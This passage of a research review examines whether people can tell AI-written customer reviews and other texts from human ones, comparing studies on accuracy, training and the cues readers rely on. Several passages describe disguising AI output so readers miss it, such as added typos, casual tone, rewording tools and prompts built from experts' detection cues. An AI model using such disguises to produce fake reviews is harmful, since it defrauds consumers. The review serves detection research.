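| Meng and colleagues | 288 | 50.8% | 36% | 34% | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Fröhnel and colleagues | 151 | 53.2% | – | – | at least 0.16 | – |

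In every experiment where c is known, people leaned toward answering "human", just as the Chicago students leaned toward "truthful". If the *MAiDE-up* annotators had the same bias, the more likely of the two possible breakdowns of their answers is the one in which they tended to trust the reviews.

An accuracy of 53% or even 57% is too low for people to rely on their judgement of reviews when choosing a restaurant. Reviews also seem to be harder to judge than most material. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of studies on many kinds of AI-generated content, reports an average accuracy of 58%, weighted by sample size, and concludes that people don't reliably beat chance. Most of the newer experiments on consumer reviews found accuracy below 58%.

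The claim that people cannot tell AI-written reviews from human ones is stronger, and it depends heavily on the prompts. Kovács, like Meng and colleagues, found out what real reviews look like and then told a model to imitate them. Both studies show that people fail to spot AI-written reviews when someone has worked to remove the signs, but not how well people spot less careful fakes. *MAiDE-up* asked for a consistent style but never a casual one, and its annotators did much better. However, the studies differed in so many other ways, including the languages, readers and platform, that the prompt alone can't explain the better results.

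The best way to test whether disguising AI reviews makes them harder to detect would be to randomly assign readers to plain or disguised output. Neither Kovács nor Meng and colleagues did so in their main experiments. Gambetti and Han's result suggests that plain prompts may not make detection much easier, because their readers were right only 57% of the time against GPT-3, an older model, with no instructions to sound casual. However, the human reviews in that experiment came from Yelp's most diligent writers, who may have sounded more like GPT-3 than the average customer does.

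A business that wants to cheat could easily disguise its reviews the same way. It can also write "add some typos" in a prompt, and Kovács says of his own fakes, "I can do these manipulations in an afternoon." His experiments probably describe competent cheats better than the *MAiDE-up* study does. No experiment of this kind can show how many cheats are competent, because the researchers wrote all the fakes themselves.

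The disguises also limit what these experiments can show about formality. Meng and colleagues told o1 to avoid formal punctuation and sound relaxed, so formality could not be much use as a sign of AI. A reader who relied on it would have accepted many of o1's reviews as human and mistaken any carefully written human review for AI. That would produce the many errors of both kinds that the researchers observed, but random guessing with a leaning toward "real" would produce the same totals.

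Another weakness is the small number of reviews. With 288 readers, Meng and colleagues measured average accuracy on their 50 reviews very precisely, with a 95% range only about two points wide, but the result is a much less precise guide to accuracy on other reviews. If the share of people who judge a review correctly typically varies by 15 points from one review to the next, a different set of 50 could easily move the average by four points in either direction, and adding more readers wouldn't help. The researchers claim that review systems "everywhere" are now open to mechanised fraud, but they tested only 25 AI-written reviews, all of home and kitchen products and all produced by one model with one set of instructions.

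The two sets of 25 reviews were also less well matched than the paper suggests. The AI-written reviews averaged 66 words and the real ones 36. Meng and colleagues report that this and the other differences were not statistically significant, but with 25 reviews of each kind, a difference would have had to be very large to reach significance. A few long reviews probably explain most of the gap. Kovács's first study is stronger here because it used 200 reviews and the GPT-4 versions were meant to be as long as the originals.

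Lerman and colleagues, surveying earlier research, say the evidence is inconsistent on whether AI-written reviews can be detected. They attribute this partly to differences in data, labels and test conditions, and to the use of reviews that researchers generated for the studies. The table supports their assessment, since even the two studies by Kovács have different results.

Finally, participants in Meng and colleagues' experiment never learned whether they were right. Neither does anyone reading reviews online, so the experiment realistically measures what consumers do now, but it doesn't measure what they are capable of. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech native speakers read pairs of texts, one human and one AI-written, and tried to say which was which. Some learned after each pair whether they were right, and others only at the end. Those who got immediate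 feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence came to match their performance better.

That study suggests why participants in the review experiments improved so little with practice. The Czech readers started with mistaken ideas about how stiff and how readable AI writing is, and without feedback people have little chance to discover that such ideas are wrong. However, the study was not specifically about customer reviews, and well-disguised reviews might give people less to learn from.

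## Readers who do better than chance

Paid consumers did little better than guessing, but the ten native speakers who judged *MAiDE-up*'s hotel reviews were right 71.5% of the time. Several other groups have also clearly beaten chance, and a few people are almost never wrong. The studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell why these readers do better.

### An open quiz on hotel reviews

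The closest match to the consumer experiments is "Bot or Not?", a public online quiz that Claire Hardaker and Georgina Brown lead at Lancaster University. Each player labels 15 positive hotel reviews as human or AI-generated. The team's running results page, *Text editions*, lists 7,066 scored responses by 20 July 2026, with an average score of 9.71 out of 15, or about 65%. If players favored neither answer, that would mean a d′ of about 0.76, well above the paid consumers' but below the *MAiDE-up* annotators'.

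The quiz draws each player's reviews at random from a bank of 400. Half of the bank is AI-written, and the other half comes from Ott and colleagues' 2011 set of Chicago hotel reviews. Lancaster University doesn't say whether it used the truthful Chicago reviews, the invented ones or both. People certainly wrote the Chicago reviews, because they predate ChatGPT by more than a decade. Researchers who collect recent reviews from a platform can't be as certain that people wrote them.

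Amy Dixon, who produced the AI-written half, used three levels of prompt. The simplest asked for a positive review of "Hotel XYZ", the name that replaces every real hotel's in the quiz. The middle level also asked for specific details, and the most elaborate asked for a range of details and some typing errors. Because players get a random mixture, their results could measure how much a careful prompt lowers detection, but so far the team has posted only the overall average.

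The spread of scores suggests that some players are much better than others. If everyone had the same 65% chance of getting each review right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.85 points. The actual figure is 2.24, which implies that players' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A player one standard deviation above average would be right nearly 74% of the time. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, luck accounted for most of the variation.

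Lancaster University warns that the average is not an estimate for the general public, because players choose to take part. People who choose to take a quiz about spotting AI probably know more about the subject than people paid by researchers to label reviews, and some groups took the quiz as part of their training. Lancaster University's *Original editions*, an overview of this quiz and two similar ones on speech and music, adds that the responses are counted by submission, so someone who plays twice is counted twice.

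The mix of players has also changed. In February 2026 the average was 60.7%, based on 589 responses. On 4 July *The Guardian* ran a feature on how AI is changing language, which opened with a miniature version of the quiz, and many new players followed. The two averages imply that responses since February averaged about 65%. With so many responses, the rise is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that people are getting better at the task, because many of the new players came from the *Guardian* feature and some had probably just practised on the miniature version.

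An earlier version of the quiz, which closed in May 2025 after 957 responses, cannot serve as a baseline because its average score of 7.19 reflects both how accurate players were and how willing they were to answer "definitely". A correct "definitely" earned one point and a correct "maybe" earned half a point, so a player who correctly answered "maybe" every time would have got only half marks. The scoring also encouraged players to overstate their certainty, so the team now records confidence separately.

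### People who write with AI

A small group of freelancers scored much higher. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine native English speakers to judge non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words from American newspapers and magazines. A language model wrote a counterpart to each human article, with the same title and subtitle. The freelancers labelled each article, rated their confidence and explained their decision in a paragraph.

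In the first experiment, all nine annotators read the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of them didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. These non-experts caught 56.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. The other five, the experts, often used language models for writing, such as editing and copywriting. They caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%, for a d′ of about 3.3. The non-experts were almost as confident as the experts, rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4.

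Nine people is a tiny sample, so it matters how the researchers chose them. They started with five annotators, one of whom edited AI-written text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then found four more people with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well. This is stronger evidence than testing nine people and calling the top scorers experts. It still doesn't prove that using AI taught them the skill, because people who edit for a living may already have been unusually careful readers.

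The experts then judged another 240 articles, including some by newer models and some that the researchers had disguised. Individually, they were right about 91% of the time across all 300 articles, with a range from 79% to 96%. The majority verdict of the five was right on 299. The one error was an AI-written article judged to be human, so no human-written article was mistaken for AI.

Skill at spotting AI-written articles doesn't always carry over to a new model. The expert with the lowest score caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three experiments, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time. This annotator took informal language as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of contractions and slang. When the researchers told o1-pro to evade detection, the annotator caught none of its articles.

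These results may not carry over to customer reviews, and Russell and colleagues make no claims about other kinds of text. A professionally edited article is very different from a 40-word hotel review. The annotators also had more time. They earned two dollars per article, or 15 to 30 dollars an hour, so they spent roughly four to eight minutes on each, while Meng and colleagues expected participants to spend about 12 seconds per review.

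### Native speakers who study language models

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tried to find the upper limit of human performance. Their 19 annotators, from final-year students to postdoctoral researchers, all worked on language models and judged texts in their native languages. They judged almost 9,000 examples in nine languages, including news, student essays, Wikipedia articles and tweets, and correctly told AI-written text from human text 87.6% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues published the study in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

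That figure isn't directly comparable with results on reviews, because in most of the tests annotators picked the human text from a pair. Under the standard signal detection model, a person who is right 87.6% of the time on pairs would be right about 79% on single texts. Accuracy also varied widely. Some annotators got every pair right, while one was at chance on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Many of the results come from one person.

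In one study, an annotator who had seen labelled examples beforehand picked the human-written text in 99.8% of 400 pairs. The only reviews among the texts were academic "meta-reviews" (summaries of referees' opinions of a research paper), not customer reviews.

Tweets are closer to hotel reviews in length, and the result for them was very different. One expert annotator judged 900 Arabic tweets in four dialects, one at a time. Language models had written 600 of them from a prompt that asked only for a random tweet in the dialect. Averaged over the dialects, the annotator caught 43% of the AI-written tweets and wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.2. This is about as bad as consumers' performance on reviews, even though nobody had told the models to disguise their writing. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the short texts and the four dialects, but with only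 one annotator, individual ability could also explain it.

### Training and feedback

If experience makes people good at spotting machine-written text, training might do the same for beginners. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested this in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, before ChatGPT existed. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Without training, the workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3.

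The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short lessons before they judged GPT-3's texts. Some read advice on which signs to trust, and their accuracy was 52%. Others practised on three texts, with the answer and an explanation after each guess, and reached 55%. The rest practised on pairs, each with one human and one machine-written text, and reached 53%. Only practice on single texts improved accuracy significantly overall, and that gain wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

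In part, these workers learned to be more suspicious. Averaged over the three kinds of text, those who practised on single texts caught about 50% of GPT-3's texts, compared with 36% for untrained workers, but they also wrongly flagged about 39% of the human texts, compared with 35%. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) rose only from roughly zero to about 0.3, while their bias toward answering "human" (c) fell from 0.38 to 0.14.

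Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, adapted this method and found no effect. They asked 252 people in Britain to judge three replies to health questions, written either by medical professionals on Reddit or by GPT-3.5. Half first practised on three other replies with feedback and hints, while the rest judged the same practice replies without learning the answers. However, with only three scored judgements per person, the experiment could easily have missed a gain like the five percentage points that Clark and colleagues found.

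The topic affected accuracy much more than the training did. Participants were right 67% of the time when judging replies about back pain and 47% when judging replies about diabetes. Having the condition, or living with someone who had it, made no difference. But each topic had only six replies, so one or two unusually convincing ones could explain the gap.

The best evidence for feedback comes from the experiment with Czech readers in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025, *PLOS One*). Participants judged 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. One passage in each pair was the real continuation of a Czech text, and the other was GPT-4o's attempt to continue it in the same style. Nobody told participants what to look for.

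The preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* reports that readers were right 65.1% of the time with immediate feedback and 55.4% without it. The 65.1% figure understates how accurate the feedback group had become by the end, because their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair of texts. At that rate, a typical reader would go from about 55% accuracy at the start to about 74% at the end, although the actual results were noisy. The readers without feedback didn't improve, and they were wrong more than half the time when they felt surest.

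Feedback doesn't always help. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) also gave immediate feedback, in a study of AI-written dating, job and Airbnb profiles, and saw no improvement, according to Milička and colleagues. The Czech participants were mostly university graduates, with an average age of 24, and may have learned faster than the average shopper would. They also practised on the output of only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would transfer to another.

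### A null result on news

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people can't tell machine-written news from human-written news. They collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who rated each fragment on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. The ratings of human and machine-written text did not differ significantly. Six language models wrote the machine text, and participants rated the output of small, freely available models about the same as GPT-4o's.

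The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the judgements were of human text. With so few, the study could easily have missed a slight ability to tell the difference, though it would probably have detected one as large as the Lancaster players'. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues report that each participant judged at least five fragments, but 1,054 people would then have made more than 5,000 judgements.

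They also found that people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate, and that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30. But when nearly every text is machine-written, anyone who tends to answer "machine" will look accurate, so these patterns could come from differences in suspicion rather than skill.

### Which conditions raise accuracy

Five conditions might explain why some readers do much better than others. Researchers have compared four of them within a single study, but this report's evidence on the fifth, text length, comes only from comparisons across studies or kinds of text.

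| Condition | Compared within one study | Only inferred across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's experience | Experts caught 93% of AI-written articles and non-experts 57% (Russell and colleagues) | Experience also helps with customer reviews |
| Text length | No controlled comparison | Long articles are easier to judge than short reviews |
| Prompt effort | Better prompts cut accuracy from 87.6% to 72.5% (Wang and colleagues) | Disguises explain why consumers did worse than the *MAiDE-up* annotators |
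| Feedback | Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback and 55.4% without (Milička and colleagues) | Feedback also helps with customer reviews |
| Number of judges | A majority vote raised accuracy from 91% to 99.7% (Russell and colleagues) | Voting would help consumers who are near chance |

**Experience** with AI is associated with the largest differences in accuracy, but nobody has randomly assigned people to write with AI for a year, so experience may not be the cause. Wang and colleagues cite a similar gap in another study, by Guo and colleagues (2023), in which frequent users of language models averaged over 90% accuracy while people who rarely or never used them were near chance. But frequent use alone doesn't seem to be enough. The Czech readers who used language models most did no better than the others, and familiarity made no difference in Meng and colleagues' experiment. The freelance experts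 may have done better because their work made them read AI-written prose closely, which a question about how often they use AI wouldn't measure. Knowing the subject also helps little. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

Text length could explain the gap between articles and reviews, since a longer text can contain more signs of machine writing, but none of these researchers tested this by showing people the same texts cut to different lengths. One result that Wang and colleagues cite suggests otherwise. Chein and colleagues (2024) found that 203 people were right 78% of the time about social media comments but only 57% of the time about news. If the comments were shorter than the news, as they usually are, the kind of text mattered more than its length.

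Wang and colleagues tested the effect of **prompt effort** more directly. After the first round, they asked their annotators to write new prompts that would correct whatever had given the AI-written texts away. The same annotators then judged the new output, and their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. The two averages aren't fully comparable because the second round left out three of the 16 datasets, but the annotators also had more practice by then, which should have made the task easier. The drop supports the idea that consumers did badly partly because Meng and colleagues and Kovács had disguised their reviews so carefully.

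Some readers can recognize AI writing even when it is disguised. Russell and colleagues paid their experts to list the signs they looked for, then gave o1-pro the list and told it to avoid those signs. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the resulting articles, although one of the four also wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written ones.

**Feedback** is the only one of the five conditions that researchers randomly assigned, so the Czech result is the best evidence that a condition causes people to improve. The gain was modest compared with the gap between the freelance experts and non-experts, but it came from just 17 pairs. It is unknown how much months of feedback would help, or whether any amount would help with short, disguised reviews.

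More judges help only when they make different mistakes. The freelance experts looked for different signs, so the other four could outvote the one who missed every disguised article. In Gârbacea and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote raised accuracy by only six points. When a review fools most readers, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single reader.

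## What readers take as signs of a machine

When a review fools most of its readers, they have probably all reacted to the same quality in it. That quality may be complexity or formality, since Ignat and colleagues remarked that their *MAiDE-up* annotators tended to label complex and formal reviews as AI-generated. Other studies suggest it could also be correct spelling and grammar, or excessive praise. A single review can have all four qualities, so a reader who distrusts it may be reacting to any of them.

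Researchers can ask readers for their reasons, but people often don't know what led them to a judgement. Checking which texts readers call AI-written is more reliable, though texts differ in many ways at once. To show that a particular feature causes suspicion, researchers have to change that feature and see whether readers' judgements change.

### The reasons readers give

The closest match to the *MAiDE-up* remark comes from *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023), which concerns a different kind of fraud, using ChatGPT to answer paid online questionnaires. The researchers took the ten longest answers from an earlier survey that asked people how they would respond to offers such as a robot salesman's huge discount on a used car. They had ChatGPT answer the same questions, then used a service called Undetectable.AI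 to reword its answers and hide their origin. Forty-two students in New Zealand, most of them in computer science, judged whether each of the 20 texts was written by a human or AI. They were right 76% of the time, identifying 73% of the AI-written answers and mistaking 21% of the human ones for AI.

Afterwards the students explained how they had decided. Thirty-two of the 42 mentioned vocabulary. They took technical, uncommon or formal words as signs of AI and slang as a sign of a person. The same number mentioned how the text was put together, associating long sentences and text that was hard to read with AI, and a conversational tone with people. Twenty-two said that spelling and grammar mistakes pointed to a human. Fewer looked for past experiences, the word "I" or emotion, and six said they relied partly on gut feeling.

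These reasons cover both formality and complexity, but in this study the students who took difficult writing as a sign of AI were right. Lebrun and colleagues measured difficulty with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on sentence and word length and is higher for easier texts. The human answers averaged 80, easy enough for an 11-year-old, and the AI-written ones averaged 39, about college level. The researchers had used Undetectable.AI's default "University" setting, which may explain much of the gap. So the students' reasons show that people can notice difficult writing and correctly link it to AI, but not that it misleads them.

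The students' belief about mistakes should not have helped them, because Undetectable.AI had introduced errors into ChatGPT's clean prose. The grammar checker Grammarly found 13 errors in the AI-written answers and 10 in the human ones. The students may have been able to tell the two sets of mistakes apart. For example, one human typed "telling met", while one AI-written answer contains the one-word sentence "Therefore." Mistakes may also have influenced the students less than they thought.

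The students' verdicts, rather than their explanations, show that they were more likely to mistake a human answer for AI if it was long. In the researchers' statistical model, the error rate rises from about 10% for a human answer of 47 words to about 39% for one of 76. Lebrun and colleagues suspect that students took length itself as a sign of AI, but then students should have caught the longer AI-written answers more easily, and they didn't. There were only ten human answers, so one or two unusual ones could be responsible for the result. One answer, apparently the longest, is oddly formal for a survey response, with phrases such as "the former", "the latter" and "one should get the vehicle appraised", and its style may have counted against it more than its length.

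The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study of newspaper articles, who could barely tell the AI-written ones from the human ones, gave some of the same reasons. They took any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of AI. They also attributed neutral writing to AI, which caused many of their false alarms. This is some of the clearest evidence that a belief close to "formal means AI" leads people to misjudge human writers. But the non-experts also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, the opposite of what the New Zealand students believed.

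The experts in the same study also mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, more often than anything else. They looked for particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", rather than for difficult words in general. But when they mistook a human article for an AI-written one, they mentioned vocabulary in about 31% of their explanations, typically because the journalist had used one of the suspect words. One expert, who relied on such words more than the others, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round where the AI-written ones came from Anthropic's Claude.

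The expert who took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human writer made the opposite mistake about formality. None of this expert's explanations mentioned formality in two earlier rounds, but 67% and 83% did in the two o1-pro rounds. Russell and colleagues qualify the rule in their guide to the experts' clues, saying that AI writes very formally "unless explicitly told not to".

### Readers who disagree

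People hold different beliefs about how AI writes. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 74 questionnaires from high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. More than 90% felt able to recognise AI writing at least sometimes, but their descriptions of it contradicted each other. Some called it formal or academic, others friendly. Some complained of flowery language and long sentences, others of plain words and short sentences. Some looked for mistakes, others for the lack of them. One student wrote both that AI's grammar is "extremely formal" and that it makes many grammatical errors.

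Some of these pairs only seem to contradict each other. A hotel manager's welcome letter, for example, can be both friendly and formal. The students may also have been thinking of different chatbots, or of different things they had asked a chatbot to write. But readers who think AI writes plainly will suspect different reviews from readers who think its style is flowery, so their errors will partly cancel out in an average.

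Professional translators disagreed with one another just as much when they read the same texts. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 68 translators in Milan three short stories in Italian. GPT-4o wrote two of them, and the third was a 1954 story by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Eleven translators clearly picked out Moravia's story as the human one, while nine rated it as AI-written and both of GPT-4o's as human.

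Good grammar misled some translators. Some who took one of GPT-4o's stories for human work cited its fluency and correctness. Some who took Moravia's story for AI complained about errors, which Farrell thinks Moravia probably made on purpose to suit his characters. Some translators took Moravia's rare words, such as *forbito* (eloquent) and *paltò* (coat), as signs of a creative writer, while others took them for machine errors. Only two people noticed that in one of GPT-4o's stories a character knocks on a door and a doorbell rings.

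A published story is a special case because readers expect good writing from a professional author but not from a hotel guest. Still, the translators' answers show that readers can take the same feature as a sign of either human or machine writing. The table compares the main beliefs in these four studies.

| Feature | Some readers took it as a sign of AI | Some readers took it as a sign of a human |
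|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | New Zealand students, Vermont students | No group clearly did |
| Rare or difficult words | New Zealand students, Vermont students, Russell's non-experts, translators | Translators |
| Plain, simple wording | Vermont students, translators | Translators |
| Correct grammar | Vermont students, Russell's experts | Russell's non-experts, translators |
| Mistakes | Vermont students, translators | New Zealand students, Russell's experts |
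| Neutral or restrained tone | Vermont students, Russell's non-experts | Translators |

Formality is the only feature in the table that readers consistently took as a sign of machine writing. In a 2019 study by Gârbacea and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers judging Amazon reviews also distrusted text that was "too formal". The belief is therefore common, but people may not apply it when they judge a review.

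### What their verdicts follow

To find out what people respond to in practice, Meng and colleagues calculated what share of the 288 participants had judged each of the 50 Amazon reviews correctly. They then checked whether that share was related to the review's star rating, length, writing mistakes and other features.

For human judges, star rating mattered most. They tended to call favourable reviews fake and critical ones real, no matter who had written them. The higher a real review's rating, the fewer people recognised it as real (a correlation of −0.72), while higher ratings on reviews by o1 made more people recognise them as fake (0.75). Strong praise in the text also made real reviews harder to recognise (−0.41), but that correlation is only just significant and could be due to chance, given how many features the researchers tested.

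Although the participants' accuracy was close to chance, they weren't simply guessing, because they systematically distrusted five-star reviews. This rule failed because o1 and the real customers had each written both favourable and critical reviews. It also explains why so many people mistook o1's negative reviews for human ones.

The real reviews averaged 4.4 stars, so the correlation among them must depend heavily on a few critical reviews. But the same pattern appeared in a separate set of 25 AI-written reviews, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

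It is less clear that praise made people think of a machine. The instructions in Meng and colleagues' experiment defined "fake" as AI-generated, but they also told participants to imagine flagging suspicious reviews for Amazon. People with that job would distrust gushing reviews even if AI didn't exist, since businesses have long praised themselves under false names. The participants may therefore have been looking mainly for cheats. Kovács asked people whether a human or AI had written each restaurant review, and found that ratings and emotional tone made little difference to their answers.

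Meng and colleagues also conclude that people treat flawless writing as fake, but their evidence is weak. Real reviews with more mistakes were somewhat easier to recognise as real, but the correlation of 0.35 was not significant (p = 0.086). The correlation may also be a side effect of the ratings. In the researchers' initial, larger sample of Amazon reviews, favourable reviews tended to be more polished, and two-star and three-star reviews had the most mistakes per sentence. A participant who distrusted praise would therefore have flagged more of the polished reviews even if they ignored spelling.

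The same analysis does not support the idea that complex reviews look machine-made. Meng and colleagues report no significant link between people's accuracy and a review's length or sentence structure. The one trend they mention is in the opposite direction, since real reviews with more varied sentences were slightly easier to recognise as real. But with 25 reviews of each kind, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also did not measure formality itself, and they had told o1 to avoid formal writing.

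Jakesch and colleagues studied how people judge dating, job and Airbnb profiles. Their six experiments involved 4,600 people, whose accuracy was only 50% to 52%, according to Dibia (2026) in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. Meng and colleagues report that participants took first-person words, contractions and references to family as signs of a human author. Contractions are a clear mark of informal writing. The other two cues have more to do with how personal a text is, and a personal text can still be formal, as in "My husband and I were most grateful for the assistance."

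Complexity may matter more in poetry. *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) found that readers correctly judged whether a poem was written by AI or a human only 46.6% of the time. They also rated the AI-written poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. If they are right, complexity did count against human writers, as the *MAiDE-up* remark implies. But the allusions and ambiguities that make a poem difficult have little in common with long sentences in a hotel review.

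Readers can also respond to something that measures of style miss. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help, and warned about half of them that detection software would scan the result. Another 251 people then saw pairs of these texts, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time, although the two sets of texts did not differ noticeably in range of vocabulary, sentence structure or use of pronouns.

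Tabach concludes that the judges picked up on something these measures don't capture. The statistical test behind that conclusion treats all 1,999 choices as independent, even though they involved only 41 texts, so one or two unusually human-sounding texts in the warned group could have produced the result.

### What happens when researchers change the text

Jakesch and colleagues went beyond correlations by using people's beliefs about what sounds human to fool them. They selected AI-written profiles that fitted those beliefs, and readers found the profiles "more human than human", a phrase Meng and colleagues quote. This shows that the beliefs affect people's verdicts and that a cheat could exploit them, but not which belief had the effect, because a profile selected for sounding human will differ from others in many ways.

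Kovács's experiments have the same limitation. He had GPT-4 add typos and shorten its reviews at the same time, so either change could have made them harder to spot.

Another experiment on restaurant reviews tested the effect of mistakes more directly. The researchers trained a language model on 23,500 reviews from a large platform and had it write five-star reviews, some polished and some with human-like errors. They randomly assigned 302 people to read human reviews, polished AI reviews or AI reviews with errors. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the reviews for trustworthiness, informativeness, emotional intensity, apparent effort or apparent fakeness. All three kinds of review made people more willing to visit the restaurant, by similar amounts.

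If polish made people suspicious, the polished AI-written reviews should have seemed more fake than the ones with errors. But with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Each participant also saw only one kind of review, so they couldn't compare the two as readers of a real review page can. Some participants may again have taken "fake" to mean dishonest rather than machine-written.

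Every review gave five stars, so the experiment could not test whether excessive praise raises suspicion. Its random assignment still makes it better evidence about readers' mistakes than readers' own accounts of them or Meng and colleagues' non-significant correlation.

### Accusations that nobody asked for

All these participants knew that researchers wanted their opinion of the texts, and most knew that AI might be involved. Outside experiments, people sometimes say unprompted that they suspect AI wrote a text. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that in 38 of them (4.4%), the reviewer suspected AI of writing the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, which ranged from gardening to computer security.

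Thirty-six of the accusations were clear enough to classify by their main reason:

| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd illustrations | 4 |
| Author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's usual style | 1 |

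Dibia developed these categories by reading the accusations, and none of them was formality or complexity. Some of the complaints about prose style may have involved formality, but it can't have been a common theme. Complaints that the writing was too difficult seem even less likely, and one reviewer complained of the opposite, that a book was "written for an audience of third graders". Reviewers who mentioned the quality of the writing thought it was bad rather than suspiciously good.

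At least two of the accusations were false. One reviewer said most of a 2018 book was AI-generated, and another said a 2019 book read as if copied from ChatGPT, which did not exist until 2022. Dibia suggests that "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. All six accusations in the computer security category fit this idea, because they concern certification exam guides, which are formulaic by design. When reviewers use the term this way, it reflects how much they enjoyed a book more than how they detect AI. Dibia's sample probably overstates this tendency, since it includes only dissatisfied customers.

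Wikipedia editors can tag an article as possibly AI-generated. Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 such tags from October 2024 to September 2026, about half of which came with an explanation. Editors often complained of promotional language, which they described with phrases such as "too enthusiastic" and "peacock phrasing". The Vermont students, by contrast, described AI writing as neutral and lacking in emotion or opinion.

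Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people suspect AI when writing doesn't fit its setting. Wikipedia's editors expect articles to be neutral, so enthusiasm looks wrong. Students expect their friends to have opinions and to write casually, so neutral and formal messages look wrong. One student said AI's dashes seemed "kinda out of place for a conversation that seems more informal". Many students also wrote that AI is "overly" formal or "too" detailed, which implies they were judging it against a standard.

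If this is correct, formal wording and advertising language should both make a customer review seem suspicious, because readers expect reviews to be casual and to come from someone with nothing to sell. The theory would explain why Meng and colleagues' participants distrusted favourable reviews and why the *MAiDE-up* annotators distrusted formal ones. It does not explain why Russell and colleagues' non-experts took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, since that tone is normal in a newspaper.

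People also learn from each other what to suspect. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of signs of AI writing, and those who cite it in their explanations give a narrower range of reasons than those who don't. By September 2026, editors named a feature of the text in fewer than 20% of explanations, and in most they pointed to a shared resource such as a noticeboard. The three busiest editors placed about 70% of the tags, but others later took up the same habit. People may associate formality with AI partly for the same reason. Someone who has often heard that ChatGPT sounds stiff can repeat it to a researcher without having noticed it in any review.

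### Formality, complexity, polish or praise

Excessive praise is the sign with the best evidence from customer reviews. Star ratings strongly predicted people's verdicts in two separate sets of reviews. Consistent with this, Fröhnel and colleagues found that consumers were especially bad at detecting negative AI-written reviews. But Kovács's results suggest that praise matters less when people are asked only whether a human or an AI wrote the text. The safest conclusion is that praise makes readers suspect some kind of fake.

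The sign of AI that readers name most consistently is formal writing. Amazon review judges mentioned it in 2019, questionnaire judges in 2023 and the hotel annotators in 2024, and each group was reading text from different language models. There is less evidence that formality affects readers' verdicts, and most of it concerns informal writing. Contractions made profiles seem human, and slang convinced one of Russell and colleagues' experts that a person had written o1-pro's text. This supports the idea that casual writing seems human, but not necessarily that formal writing seems machine-made, since a reader might trust a review full of slang and have no opinion about one without any.

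There is weaker evidence that readers take complexity as a sign of machine writing. The students in Lebrun and colleagues' study suspected texts that were hard to read, but the AI-written texts they saw were in fact harder to read. Porter and Machery's explanation is about poems rather than reviews. Meng and colleagues found no link between a review's sentence structure and whether readers thought a machine wrote it, and many people find simple writing suspicious. Ignat and colleagues wrote "complex and formal", but readers were probably responding mostly to the formality.

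The evidence that readers take polished writing as a sign of a machine is weaker than the evidence for any other cue. Readers disagree about whether grammar mistakes suggest a human or a machine, and removing mistakes had no measurable effect on their judgments in the one randomized experiment that tested it.

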